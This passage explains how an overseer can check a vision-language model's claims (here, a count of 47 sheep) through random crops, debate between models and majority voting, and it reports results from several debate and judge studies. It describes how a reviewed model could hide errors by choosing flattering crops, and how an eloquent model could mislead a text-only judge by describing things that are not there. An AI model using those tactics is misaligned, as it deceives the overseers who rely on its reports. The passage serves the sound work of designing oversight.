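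The model under review shouldn't choose the crops either. If 40 of its 47 marks are right, it could offer ten perfect crops and hide all seven errors. If the overseer chose ten marks at random, they would include at least one error 84% of the time. The rival may suggest places to check because its role is to expose errors, but the overseer should set the size of the crop and be able to request a wider one. A random sample of areas, as in the DISCount section, is useful for places that the rival never mentions.

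A crop that shows only one animal can hide a duplicate, so the crop's width matters. If the sheep are 60 pixels long and a mark may lie at either end of a sheep, a square 120 pixels wide, centred on the mark, is just large enough to hold the whole animal. A square 240 pixels wide also has room for a neighbour on each side.

The program must draw every mark that falls within the crop. Otherwise, the rival could show a sheep whose mark lies just outside the frame and call it unmarked. A wide crop may show several sheep, so the disputed one needs a label. The checking model in *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) gets both a clean image and a copy with numbered boxes. Providing both a clean and a marked copy of each crop would help here too, because a dot can cover a small lamb.

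It may also help to hide from the overseer which model is making the claim, because an overseer who knows that a crop comes from a usually reliable model may look at it less carefully. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a test of models that click on things in screenshots. The model that scores each click sees a crop with a marker on it but isn't told which model chose the spot.

### When a crop means nothing to the overseer

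A text-only language model cannot use an image crop, so it has to rely on another model's description. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested such a model as a judge on general questions about images. The judge received only the arguments and descriptions given by vision-language models, two of which were versions of Molmo.

They used only questions on which two models disagreed, and each model defended its original answer. For comparison, the judge also questioned one model at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

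| Model | Its own answer | Judge questions this model alone | Judge hears it debate another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Much of the rise for the two Molmo models presumably comes from the judge siding with their opponents. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, accuracy with debate was 5.5 points higher than the model's own accuracy, but only 0.6 points higher than the judge's accuracy when questioning it alone. When questioned alone, the other three models convinced the judge more often than they were right.

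A judge who can't see the picture can't check Molmo's points against it. If one model says there is an unmarked lamb at (410, 220) and the other says it is a stone, the judge can't look to see which is right. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't there.

A detailed answer may also seem more convincing than it should. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers about an image was better. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, so it made little use of the image. Four model judges with reported figures were 41 to 60 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. This bias toward informative answers was generally stronger without the image.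 A list of 47 coordinates could therefore win over "about 40 sheep" because it contains more detail.

The effect of debate also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop.

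*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. A text-only overseer could apply this by sending the disputed crop to several other models. Each would count the sheep in it without being told what the dispute is about or what the others answered. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

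The overseer needs some evidence for that 10%. People could supply crops with known counts, including empty ones and some with half-hidden lambs, and the overseer could compare the models' answers with those counts. Without such a test, the overseer can report that the models agree on 47 sheep but can't estimate how likely that count is to be right.
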